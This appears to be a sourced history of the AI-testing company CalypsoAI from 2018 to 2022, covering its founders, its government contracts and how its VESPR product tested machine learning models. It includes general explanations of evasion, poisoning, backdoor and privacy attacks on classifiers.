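# CalypsoAI's founding in 2018 and its early work for the US government

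## The testing problem and the company's founding, 2018 to 2019

CalypsoAI is an American company that tests and secures machine learning models, which are programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It started in California in 2018 and found early customers in the US government. In the press release that launched its testing product VESPR, CalypsoAI (2021) named the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security among the first users. Inknowvation's *Calypso AI Corporation*, a company profile in a database of federal research awards to small firms, also lists a Navy award. The models of those years mostly assigned a label or a number to an input, such as labelling a photograph as showing a truck or predicting that a customer would cancel. The company turned to chatbots and other language models only in 2023.

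Most accounts of CalypsoAI's beginnings come from the company, its investors or the founders, and they differ even on who founded it and when. They agree more closely on the problem it set out to solve. Users have trouble telling in advance whether a machine learning model will work, and the usual methods of checking software are of limited help.

### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Testers check ordinary software against a rule. If a payroll program should pay overtime above 40 hours a week, the tester enters 39, 40 and 41 hours, compares each result with the rule, and reads the code if one is wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies the same standard methods to AI that runs on hand-written procedures, which it treats as "just software".

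A machine learning model contains no such rule. Its developers run a training procedure that uses many examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to correct wrong outputs. Models that recognise objects in images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense notes that these generally have no straightforward interpretation, so reading them would not help a tester. Testers also lack a full specification to check the model against, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a truck. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how software development changes when components learn from data, describes a further difficulty called the oracle problem. For most inputs a model might receive, nobody has worked out the correct output in advance, so the tester has nothing to compare the model's answer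 with.

Testing a sample of cases works for many machines, but a learned model that handles two cases correctly may still get a case between them wrong. An engineer can load a bridge with a few weights and use physics to predict how it will handle the weights in between. According to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a Department of Defense web page from the same test office, learned models often change their output chaotically when the input changes slightly, and no underlying theory covers the space between test points.

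Developers usually hold back part of their labelled data during training, run the finished model on it, and count the correct answers. A score of 95 percent means that the model gets about 19 in 20 right on examples from the same source as its training data. A buyer can infer little from that score about how the model will perform on examples from elsewhere. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, cites work showing that deep neural networks (the many-layered models behind most image recognition) offer no statistical guarantee on data unlike their training data.

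Such a difference between the data behind a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. For example, a classifier trained on summer photographs may later have to work on photographs taken in snow. Data-processing errors can also cause a shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. A drop in recorded listening activity can mean that subscribers are listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. The same drop can appear when a step that combines two database tables fails and fills the activity column with zeros, in which case subscribers are as loyal as before and only the records are wrong.

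The two events affect the model differently, though, which makes the damage hard to estimate. Leest and colleagues simulated both and tested two existing methods of estimating a model's performance before the true outcomes are known. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data, was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the tables had failed to combine. Optimal transport, which pairs new records with old ones on the assumption that outcomes have stayed the same, was off by 0.41 and 0.05 in the same two cases. Assuming that nothing had changed gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09, so each method did worse than no method when its assumption about the cause was wrong. Waiting for the true outcomes is slow,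 because a loan may go bad only months after the lender approves it.

### Attacks, and what a tester can learn from them

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs are degraded, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. A classifier that still recognizes a truck in a blurred photograph is robust to blur. Some researchers use the word only for resistance to a malicious adversary and exclude natural shifts in the data, as in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni et al., 2026). A military user has reason to care about both, since either fog or an enemy can degrade an image.

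The standard US reference on these attacks is a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards. The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on a model in training from attacks on a model already in use.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one well-known case, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. Early work on image classifiers treated the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest alteration δ to an image x that makes a classifier f return a chosen wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. If δ is small enough, a person can't see the difference. Attackers with access to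 the model's internals can calculate how changing each pixel affects the model's error, then adjust each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases it.

White-box and black-box methods differ in this access. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's internals, such as its parameters, and can make the calculation just described. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at outputs, as a customer of an online image-labelling service can. Black-box access is often sufficient for evasion, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Mueller's undated interview with CalypsoAI's Davey Gibian, *AI Security with Adversarial Robustness and Explainable AI*, describes the process in lay terms: attackers build models that "repeatedly make minute changes to another model's inputs" until the changes add up to a wrong answer. White-box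 access still matters to a tester because it allows a check against the best-informed attacker. If a vendor refuses an outside firm this access, the firm can still find weaknesses, but it has less reason to conclude that none are left.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let later malicious messages through. Backdoors, a variant of data poisoning, ought to worry buyers more. An attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, and the model learns to connect the patch with the false label. Ordinary test images don't have the patch, so the model can pass an ordinary test and still fail whenever the attacker chooses.

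A privacy attack queries a model to learn about its training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who finds out that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so in one simple version of the attack, the attacker measures the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the error is below a threshold.

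Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a model gave a particular output. For example, a heat map laid over a photograph might show that a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, and so might miss ships in dry dock. Explanations help testers look for backdoors, but they also help attackers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used explainability techniques to design poisoning attacks on malware detectors.

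It is harder to say how much of this was a practical danger. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many evasion attacks have worked only in research settings, and that poisoning is difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. Real attackers' methods can be crude. In one study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. A testing company that prepared its customers only for mathematically refined attacks would have missed these examples.

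Defences were, and still are, weaker than attacks. One group of researchers broke 13 published defences against evasion, and another bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples. Training a model on adversarial examples makes it more resistant to them, but usually somewhat less accurate on clean data. A company starting in 2018 could therefore offer to find weaknesses more confidently than it could offer to fix them.

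### The people who started the company

Neil Serebryany, the chief executive, was "one of the world's youngest venture capital investors" and then a civilian at the Department of Defense, according to his Solutions Review author biography, *Neil Serebryany*. The biography is promotional and gives no dates, fund or office. NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile of CalypsoAI by another security vendor, adds that he worked on strategies for using AI in defence.

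Davey Gibian's career is better documented. He had worked in finance and then co-founded two data ventures, Office:MG and Symkala, according to *Davey Gibian*, an official biography from the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the programme that brought him into the White House. He later worked in business development at Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government clients, and at 0ptimus, a data science firm. The Cipher Brief (2021), in a speaker's biography for an online briefing, instead describes his Palantir job as leading teams of data scientists, and mentions service in the US Air Force. As a fellow, Gibian worked on cybersecurity and AI strategy for an office of the Department of Transportation. He also worked on AI strategy at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.

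Victor Ardulov supplied the research background. In a curriculum vitae, Ardulov (2021) says he started as co-founder and chief scientist in September 2018. He had just left HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, and was a year into a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California. NSFOCUS reports that he and Serebryany met while he was at that university. His academic work analysed speech and behaviour in settings such as forensic interviews with children, a subject not closely related to defence. He stayed in the doctoral programme until 2022, and in a later curriculum vitae Ardulov (2022) describes the CalypsoAI position as remote and part time. In a résumé, Ardulov (2023) says he drew up the first technical road map while the company was raising money.

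Much less information is available about Ilja Moisejevs. Inknowvation lists him as head of product and vice president of operations. Ardulov's publication list includes a 2020 patent for measuring model robustness, with Moisejevs, Serebryany, Gibian, Ardulov and a fifth person as inventors.

### Why they said they started it

Under Serebryany, CalypsoAI traced its founding to abandoned government AI projects. In the 2021 press release, the company wrote that its founders were building AI inside the government and "kept running into the challenge of trust". By its account, projects stalled or were abandoned before anyone had used them because the models lacked validation and security, and the founders left to build a product that would provide both. The release, which also promoted that product, does not identify the projects or agencies or give the number of failures, so readers cannot check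 how common they were. The general difficulty of testing AI is real, since the Pentagon's test office wrote in 2025 that traditional comprehensive testing was no longer feasible for many AI components. But CalypsoAI is the only source for the claim that this difficulty ended particular projects in 2017 or 2018.

In an earlier account, Gibian put more emphasis on attackers. In 2019 he told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the algorithms he had encountered in government were "incredibly easy to hack". He argued that this was because the data scientists who build them seldom have a background in cybersecurity and so have not been trained to think like an adversary. As an example of poisoning, he described an AI-based security system that takes in slightly bad data over a long period until "bad behaviour is masked as good behaviour", after which an intruder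 can pass as harmless.

Gibian told Information Age that senior officers often talked about the weaknesses of AI and the need for secure, explainable systems, but lacked a way to achieve them. His account fits the state of the research, which had produced many attacks but few dependable defences. However, he had a product to sell, and the magazine quoted no officer to confirm what he said.

The product at that point was a cloud service that the magazine described as an explainability tool. It modelled how a customer's algorithm normally behaved and measured how susceptible the algorithm was to attack, so that anomalies would be easier to notice. The company had begun trials with financial and insurance firms. Gibian said that where lives are at stake, organisations should slow down and hold AI back until it meets set criteria.

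### Where the accounts disagree

Sources disagree about who founded CalypsoAI. Solutions Review and Inknowvation both call Serebryany the founder, and Inknowvation lists Ardulov as a co-founder and Gibian only as "CBO", presumably chief business officer. Mueller calls Gibian the founder, and the 2019 interview also describes him as founding the firm, without mentioning Serebryany. The Cipher Brief calls Gibian a co-founder. In 2025, NSFOCUS named Serebryany and Ardulov as the core of the founding team and left out Gibian. None of these sources calls Moisejevs a founder. Most plausibly, Serebryany, Gibian and Ardulov started the company together, and each biography emphasized its own subject's role. Later accounts may omit Gibian because he left early.

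The evidence supports 2018 better than 2019 as the founding year. The company itself gives 2018, Ardulov's start date was September 2018, and Gibian said in 2019 that he had left the White House the year before. The Inknowvation database lists 2019 without giving a basis. It may have picked up a later registration, but that is a guess.

Descriptions of the founders' backgrounds have grown over time. In 2021 CalypsoAI called them veterans of the Department of Defense and of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, adds NASA. Paladin Capital Group, an investor, gives the fullest description. On its portfolio page, *Calypso AI*, it writes that "an elite U.S. government research team" founded the company and that its leaders are AI experts from DARPA, NASA, the armed forces and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA.

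The founders' careers support some of this. Serebryany and Gibian both worked in or with the Defense Department, and Gibian's Air Force service accounts for the reference to the armed forces. The NASA connection seems to be Ardulov's time at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He lists a summer internship there in 2015, during which he built a tool for viewing maps of Mars, and some months as a volunteer in 2016. That hardly makes him a NASA veteran. DARPA does not appear in any of the three men's biographies. Serebryany's civilian post could have been there, since DARPA is part of the Defense Department, and the phrase may also cover employees who were not founders. Contrary to the press release, not all of the founders left the government to start the company, since Ardulov came from a private laboratory and a university.

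### Departures

Gibian was the first of the three to leave. By 31 March 2021, more than two months before VESPR's public launch, The Cipher Brief was introducing him as vice president for intelligence innovation at Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence. Inknowvation still listed him among CalypsoAI's key people in a profile last edited in November 2021. The job titles it gives, including Moisejevs's, are therefore evidence that a person held a post at some time, but poor evidence of when.

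Ardulov says he left CalypsoAI in September 2022 and started his next job, at Amazon Web Services, that August. He had described the CalypsoAI role as part time, which could explain the month's overlap. NSFOCUS puts his departure in October 2022, citing his personal website and a contact directory, but his own date is preferable. Serebryany stayed on as chief executive.

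## First customers, investors and federal contracts, 2019 to 2022

### Who paid first

CalypsoAI's first known users were private companies. In 2019 Gibian described trials with financial and insurance firms. Information Age also reported that KJR, an Australian consultancy, was helping CalypsoAI try out its technology in Australian businesses. KJR's chief technology officer, Mark Pedersen, told the magazine that KJR was getting "daily" enquiries about AI. Neither Pedersen nor Gibian said whether any of these businesses had bought anything.

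In July 2020, Axios' *AI security and ethics startup CalypsoAI lands $13 million in funding* reported that the company had 17 employees. It also reported that customers, mostly in the federal government and financial services, had been paying for about a year, which would mean since mid-2019. The earliest federal award on record, from the Navy, began only in November 2019, yet according to a later podcast summary of an interview with Serebryany, the government was the company's first paying customer.

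These accounts are consistent if the 2019 trials were free and "about a year" was rounded up from eight months. Otherwise, either a private firm paid before the government did, or an agency paid in mid-2019 and left no public record. None of the accounts names a customer in finance, so only the government side of the early business can be checked.

### Three research awards

CalypsoAI's federal awards on record all came from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Congress set it up in 1982 to fund research and development at companies with no more than 500 employees, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and eleven federal agencies take part. A firm usually starts with a phase I award, which pays for a short feasibility study. If the agency likes the result, it can fund development with a much larger phase II award. An SBIR award is good evidence that an agency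 wanted the research, but weaker evidence that anyone there later used the product.

Inknowvation lists three such projects for CalypsoAI, with these dates and amounts:

| Project | Phase | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, model certification | I | 21 November 2019 to 20 April 2020 | $149,855 |
| Air Force, "Secure AI" | I | 12 December 2019 to 12 December 2020 | $49,983 |
| Air Force, "Secure AI" | II | 14 August 2020 to 14 January 2022 | $3,250,000 |
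| Air Force, radar imagery | I | 5 November 2021 to 3 February 2022 | $49,589 |
| Air Force, radar imagery | II | 18 July 2022 to 23 October 2023 | $735,253 |
| Total | | | $4,234,680 |

Gibian was the principal investigator on the Navy project, *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI*. CalypsoAI proposed to find ways of testing models and to work out how the Navy could certify a model before putting it on government networks. The tests would cover robustness to attacks and ordinary errors, as well as "operational explainability", meaning whether and how a model does what it is supposed to do. In the proposal, the company said it expected the research to lead to a product. It counted future security standards and certification requirements among the ways to make money from that product, so it had a financial interest in mandatory testing from the start.

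No second phase followed. The Navy could easily have bought more, because two weeks before the study began, its aircraft research centre had signed a basic ordering agreement with CalypsoAI that set the terms for any orders over the next five years. *Basic Ordering Agreement N6833520G1039*, a page on the federal contract tracker HigherGov, shows that the agreement closed with $149,855 committed in total. That is exactly the price of the study, so the Navy ordered nothing else under it. The page is also a second source for the Navy figure, whereas the Air Force figures rest on Inknowvation's copies of the award data.

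The Air Force project was far more important to the company. In the first phase of *Secure AI*, with Ardulov as principal investigator, CalypsoAI offered to assess the robustness of AI systems with or without access to their internals. It would support the Air Force's own model developers and supply a tool for checking models from outside vendors. It also promised access to a "proprietary automated attack generator", which would keep testing models after the Air Force deployed them.

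The second phase was 65 times as large as the first and began four months before the first was due to end. CalypsoAI agreed to adapt Vespr, already its "flagship product", to Air Force workflows and compliance rules, and to test it repeatedly with users there. It also agreed to design reports for senior leaders on AI projects across the service, and to continue its research on attacks relevant to Air Force missions. The award record describes the planned work but not its results.

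The $3.25 million contract was large for a company with 17 employees. HiddenLayer, a later start-up in the same field, announced a $1.25 million phase II Air Force contract (HiddenLayer, 2023). Enveil, a data-security company, received about $1.8 million over both phases of *Cognitive Aerospace Trusted Edge Sensing*. CalypsoAI's contract was the largest of the three, but three contracts are too few to establish what was normal.

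The last project concerned synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, and works at night and through cloud. *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions* (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence) describes a plan to work with the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which analyses foreign air and space threats, on new ways to measure the performance of machine learning models. The project may have become specific to radar only in its second phase. Inknowvation's company profile gives it a more general title about testing third-party models for the Air Force, and the phase I summary is about buyers who know little about the models they get from outside vendors.

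CalypsoAI announced the radar work in August 2022. According to the announcement, as reported in Intelligence Community News' *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC*, radar satellites and aircraft were producing more data than analysts could handle without automation. The company said it would extend its testing product to the models used for this automation, and hoped to give the centre a standard process for developing and evaluating them.

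Together the three projects came to about $4.23 million over four years, and "Secure AI" accounted for more than three quarters of that. Inknowvation's profile of the company, last edited in November 2021, lists its revenue as $2.5 million to $5 million. If that is roughly right, the Air Force was probably the company's largest customer, because the second phase of "Secure AI" alone was worth about $2.3 million a year while it ran.

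### The 2020 funding round, CalypsoAI Labs and the advisers

Investors put in about three times the value of those federal awards. The $13 million round of July 2020 was a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Paladin Capital Group led it, and the other named investors were 8VC, Pallas Ventures, Manta Ray Ventures, Frontline Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Lockheed Martin Ventures. Paladin had first invested in March 2020, according to its portfolio page, and has since sold its stake or otherwise exited.

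CalypsoAI announced the funding in a release that its lead investor, Paladin Capital Group, posted as *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Company CalypsoAI Announces $13 Million in Series A Funding*. The company said it would use the money to expand abroad, add business customers and develop its products further. It called Europe a key market because of Europe's lead in regulating technology. Mourad Yesayan, a managing director at Paladin, joined the board.

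Lockheed Martin Ventures is the investment arm of one of the largest defence contractors. Its general manager, Chris Moran, explained the investment in the release carried by Venture Capital Access Online. He said responsible AI was "of the utmost importance to Lockheed Martin customers" and that the two companies would work together on future systems. He did not mention a purchase, so his statement is evidence that Lockheed Martin was a strategic investor, but not that it was a customer.

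CalypsoAI was offering to help clients keep their AI free of bias, but Axios observed that the people in the company's team photo appeared to be overwhelmingly male and white. The company replied that it was working on diversity "like the rest of the tech community" and was hiring a woman for a senior leadership position.

The funding release also mentioned CalypsoAI Labs, a unit set up earlier in 2020 and based in the Washington area. It was meant to build custom national security applications with government agencies, universities and private firms, while the main company sold software more widely. SecurityWeek's *AI Cybersecurity Company CalypsoAI Raises $13 Million* described both the unit and Vespr, so the product's name was public about a year before its official launch. The record of the radar award identifies Labs as Future Tense LLC, doing business as CalypsoAI Labs, but lists the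 award under Calypso AI Corporation. Future Tense was presumably a subsidiary, although the record does not show how the two companies were related.

Tony DeMartino, founding partner of the consultancy Pallas Advisors, became chair of CalypsoAI's National Security Advisory Board in the same month as the funding round. Pallas Advisors' *Tony DeMartino Joins Calypso AI* (2020) said that the board's members had held leadership positions in government, business and academia, but did not name them. Pallas Ventures, an investor in the round, shares the consultancy's name. If the two firms were connected, DeMartino had a financial reason to want CalypsoAI to succeed, which matters because the company quoted DeMartino's praise for VESPR in its 2021 launch release.

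David Spirk, who had just been chief data officer of the Department of Defense, became a special adviser to the company in June 2022, according to CalypsoAI (2022). People like DeMartino and Spirk could help a small firm understand how the Pentagon buys things and whom to talk to, but their involvement is little evidence of how well the product worked.

### The $249 million agreement

In early 2022 CalypsoAI became associated with a much larger federal purchasing effort, with a ceiling of a little over $249 million. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, wanted to give military organisations a quick way to buy AI testing. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported on its February 2021 request for proposals, which covered the Defense Department and potentially the rest of the government.

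That figure is the most that agencies may spend. JAIC was offering blanket purchase agreements, which settle terms with a vendor in advance so that agencies can later place orders with less paperwork. Signing one does not commit the government to spend any particular amount. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021), a record of the request, shows that the details of the work were left to "individual call orders", and vendors earn money only from those orders. If agencies ordered $2 million of testing in five years, the vendors would have $2 million to divide among themselves, however high the ceiling was.

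*DoD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (Edwards, 2021) reported that JAIC expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements. JAIC eventually announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large.

CalypsoAI was a junior partner to Noblis, a non-profit technology contractor and one of the 79. Noblis' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Fact Sheet* (2023) lists Noblis as the prime contractor and CalypsoAI and a company called i3 as "teammates" on an agreement running from February 2022 to February 2027. CalypsoAI could earn money this way only if an agency placed an order, chose Noblis to fill it, and needed CalypsoAI's part of the work. In the fact sheet, Noblis also promised that the team would ensure AI gave "the right answer every time". Testing a learned model on a sample of inputs cannot establish this.

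CalypsoAI was fairly careful to describe the $249 million figure as a ceiling. It did so in the headline and first sentence of its release of 1 March 2022, which Paladin Capital Group reposted as *Paladin Portfolio Company CalypsoAI to Support $249 Million-Ceiling Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2022). The release also names Noblis and i3 as partners. Other announcements were less careful. GovConWire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DoD BPA to Serve as Government-Wide AI Partner* (2022) treated the same figure as the size of another vendor's award, and Octo, a data-management company, announced a place on a "$249 million" agreement. Awards of that size to each of the 79 vendors would have committed the Pentagon to almost $20 billion for testing AI.

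There is no public sign that any orders reached CalypsoAI. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* showed $0 committed across all the agreements as of November 2025, nearly four years into their five-year term. HigherGov's entry for Scale AI, *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, also showed no orders as of April 2025. A tracking service can miss orders, and it might not show a payment from Noblis to a partner. HigherGov's ceiling figures also conflict. The Scale AI entry gives $249 million, while the overall entry gives $15 million, a figure that JAIC used for the limit on "each agreement award". But if agencies had used these agreements heavily, some trace should have appeared.

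The Pentagon encouraged buyers to place orders, but none are recorded. In a guide, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over from JAIC, offered buyers expert help with writing requirements, researching the market and managing the contract. The available services ranged from preparing datasets to testing whether users would accept a finished system.

A similar agreement followed in July 2022 for preparing data for military AI. Noblis was again a prime contractor and CalypsoAI again a member of its team, under a ceiling of $241.6 million (Noblis, 2022). CalypsoAI's recorded defence awards add up to less than one percent of the two agreements' combined ceiling of almost half a billion dollars.

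CalypsoAI also tried to reach agencies through ECS, a federal contractor that planned to add the start-up's software to its own testing services. CIO Influence's *CalypsoAI Announces Partnership with ECS to Develop Solutions for Trustworthy AI* mentions the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services as places where the partnership could speed up the use of AI, not as existing customers.

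### Homeland Security and the Coast Guard

Almost every customer list CalypsoAI published includes the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), beginning with the "early adopters" in the 2021 launch release. In January 2022 Mitchell Sipus, the director of product, also named the Coast Guard as a customer, according to GovConWire's *CalypsoAI's Mitchell Sipus*. The Coast Guard is part of DHS, so it may not have been a separate customer.

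CalypsoAI described the work most fully in a release from October 2022. It said that the department's Science and Technology Directorate had already used VESPR Validate to test models for screening airline passengers, and that the company would now add tools for testing models that detect banned items in X-ray images of carry-on bags (CalypsoAI, 2022). Transportation Security Administration officers study these images themselves, which is tiring, and a DHS research programme called Screening at Speed aimed to automate some of the work. CalypsoAI said that its testing had "saved critical time", but it did not say how much, or give a contract number or a price.

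No public award record for this work has been found for either DHS or the Coast Guard, and Inknowvation's list of SBIR awards contains none from the department. The work could still have been real, since DHS might have paid through a larger contractor or tried the software without paying. The release also names the directorate, the programme and the type of image, which makes it more believable than a bare entry in a customer list. But the claims that DHS was a customer and that the testing saved time both rest on the company's word.

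Two databases list the same amount for the Navy's payment to CalypsoAI, but the company left the Navy out of the customer lists in its 2021 and 2022 releases. The work was a five-month study with no second phase, so the company may have thought it too small to advertise.

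## VESPR and how it tested models, 2020 to 2022

### From attack generator to development toolkit

CalypsoAI was offering testing tools before it had a product called VESPR. In July 2019 the company described a suite of tools for explainability, robustness and reporting in an email to NIST titled *RE: A Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards* (Calypso AI, 2019). It said that most of its experience was with images and cybersecurity data. It also offered a security certification that "ensures AI models are hardened against all types of adversarial attacks", including evasion, poisoning and theft of the model or its data. No tester could have delivered that in 2019, because nobody knew how to protect a model against all of these attacks.

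The "automated attack generator" in the Air Force proposal of December 2019 was a narrower idea. Such software alters inputs, feeds them to a model and records which ones the model gets wrong. The proposal did not use the name VESPR, which appeared a few weeks later. TrademarkDir's *VESPR Trademark*, a copy of the registration record, gives 19 January 2020 as the date of first commercial use, though applicants supply that date themselves. CalypsoAI applied for the trademark on 10 June 2020, exactly a year before the public launch. The application covered software for "developing, validating, deploying, monitoring, and securing" AI systems.

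The product also put development first. In the second phase of *Secure AI*, which began in August 2020, CalypsoAI described Vespr as "an end-to-end AI development toolkit" with validation, explainability and security built in. A customer would build a model inside the software, which would test it along the way. On his personal website, *Victor Ardulov's Homepage*, Ardulov describes his part as codifying good machine learning practice and finding ways to build "measured model testing into a product". Testing during development lets a developer who finds a weakness early change the training data and train again, but it only helps customers who build their own models.

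CalypsoAI publicly launched VESPR on 10 June 2021, calling it the "first secure end-to-end AI security tool" and saying it could handle systems "from computer vision to natural language processing". Whether it was first depends on what "end-to-end" means, because free tools already existed for parts of the job. CalypsoAI itself had pointed NIST to three of them in 2019, all from IBM and for checking robustness to attack.

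Ten weeks later, CalypsoAI (2021) wrote in comments to NIST on managing AI risk that VESPR supported classification models built from images or tables, and regression models, which predict a number, built from tables. The comments did not mention language. The company may have done language work for particular customers, but the launch release probably overstated what VESPR could do.

### From building models to judging them

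The August comments also described a second application, Fortika, a test suite for image classifiers and for object detectors, which locate things within an image. CalypsoAI presented it as a product for senior executives, not as a development tool. By November 2021 the company was advertising the same kind of service under the older name, VESPR. CalypsoAI's *VESPR Validate* (2021) offered developers and adopters "testing that ensures models are validated and deployment-ready". No public document connects Validate to Fortika.

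CalypsoAI kept the development tool for a while. In February 2022, Serebryany (2022) still wrote about models "developed through the platform" in *The Importance of Verification and Validation on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and added that VESPR could also evaluate models trained elsewhere. But by then Carahsoft, which resells technology to government agencies, was calling the product an "independent model validation platform" in its sales material, *CalypsoAI Solutions for the Public Sector*. Carahsoft listed performance, security, resilience and privacy as the main things to measure. Explainability, a feature CalypsoAI had promoted in 2019, was not on the list. CalypsoAI had told NIST in August 2021 that methods of explaining a model's output vary widely in usefulness and "are often subjective", which makes them awkward to put in a standard test.

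Judging finished models opened a larger market, since many agencies buy their models from vendors, but it ruled out some tests. A 2021 demonstration video, known from a single written description, showed VESPR simulating noise and data poisoning on a table of conflict events in Ukraine. To simulate poisoning, a tester corrupts part of the training data, retrains the model and measures how much worse it gets, which isn't possible with only a finished model. The published descriptions of Validate list evasion and privacy attacks but not poisoning. A vendor's model that already had a backdoor could therefore have done well on every listed test, unless one of the altered images happened to trigger the backdoor.

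### A test from upload to decision

According to CalypsoAI (2022), in comments on a later NIST draft, a test of a finished model began with subject experts and the officials responsible for the mission matching the test settings to the conditions they expected. In separate comments that year, CalypsoAI gave "the amount of fog to expect" as an example of what such experts know and a data scientist might not.

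Users could then "simply upload an algorithm and a batch of test data", Mitchell Sipus wrote in an article sponsored by CalypsoAI. The data needed labels so that the software could count right and wrong answers. Carahsoft lists PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most common frameworks for building neural networks, as supported formats for testing models on video. Serebryany told VentureBeat that data scientists could also use a software development kit to run the tests from their own notebooks, the documents in which they write and run code. He said the tests needed only a subset of data to run the model on, not all of the training data.

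Stephen LaBella of One Stop Systems, a hardware maker that worked with CalypsoAI, wrote on his company's website that Validate altered *training* data to see how a model would cope with degraded conditions. If LaBella was right, the results could overstate a model's performance, because it would already have learned from those examples. Using separate test data, as Sipus described, is the sounder method.

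Next, the software damaged the images as cameras and networks do. It simulated digital noise, poor focus, movement, compression and the distortion from enlarging a small picture. In an example Serebryany gave, CalypsoAI took an image classifier published by DeepMind that got 99 percent right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The company applied five kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Accuracy fell to between 7.8 and 11.3 percent, about the same as guessing.

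That result is strange because slight blur should do less harm than heavy blur, yet the scores hardly varied across 25 tests of different kinds and strengths. Perhaps even the mildest setting was severe for images only 32 pixels wide. Or there may have been a mistake in the set-up, such as feeding the model pixel values on a different scale from the one it had learned on, which would ruin its answers with or without blur. Readers can't tell, because Serebryany gave only the range of scores and not the score for each test. He also described the 99 percent as accuracy on "in-sample" images, a term that usually means the data used to build a model. If he meant it that way, the starting figure was too high.

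CalypsoAI reported a more believable pattern to NIST in 2021, from its own unpublished research. One type of noise barely affected one accurate model but reduced another to random guessing. The company gave no figures and did not identify the models, but the result is still a good argument for testing models with noise, because a buyer comparing the two on clean images would not have seen this difference.

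The tests also covered weather. Carahsoft describes "physics-based weather simulations", and Sipus gave snow as an example. Such simulators typically calculate how fog or snow would scatter light on its way to the camera, so that distant objects fade more than near ones. *VESPR Validate*, an undated CalypsoAI sheet for government buyers, advertised this for drone imagery in particular. Simulation is far cheaper than flying a drone in a snowstorm, but it adds a source of error, since a model may work in simulated snow and fail in real snow.

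The software then ran evasion and privacy attacks on the model. In a later capability statement hosted by IARPA, CalypsoAI said that Validate included white-box and black-box tests, including model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct features of its training data, such as an approximate face from a face-recognition model. Carahsoft says the whole suite has "over 15 tests" but does not list them all.

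At the end, the software produced a report on how the model had performed, the context it was meant for and the reasons for the decision about it. CalypsoAI said the report used plain language, images and graphs so that people without technical training could discuss it. Serebryany said they could use the model on its own, use it with a person reviewing some of its decisions, or not use it.

The accounts differ on who decided what counted as a pass. LaBella wrote that Validate gave an acceptable range within which users could trust a model. But Sipus wrote that "there are no universal benchmarks" for how algorithms should perform, and in 2022 the company asked NIST for guidance to help organisations set their own thresholds. The customer most likely had to choose the threshold, which may have been the hardest part of the process for an agency that bought the product because it lacked expertise.

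### The founders' patents

The founders also patented ways of testing models. The US patent office issued the most recent patent, US 11899794, "Machine learning model robustness characterization", on 13 February 2024. Patent Leaderboard, a database of inventors, lists Brendan Thomas Quinlivan, Ardulov, Moisejevs and Gibian as Serebryany's co-inventors. Gibian had left the company about three years before the patent was issued, and Ardulov more than a year before.

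Patent Leaderboard's *Victor Ardulov* lists an earlier patent, US 10846407, with the same title and the same five inventors, issued on 24 November 2020. The 2024 patent is probably a continuation, which lets inventors seek further claims based on an earlier application. If so, the underlying work dates from 2020 or before, when VESPR was still new.

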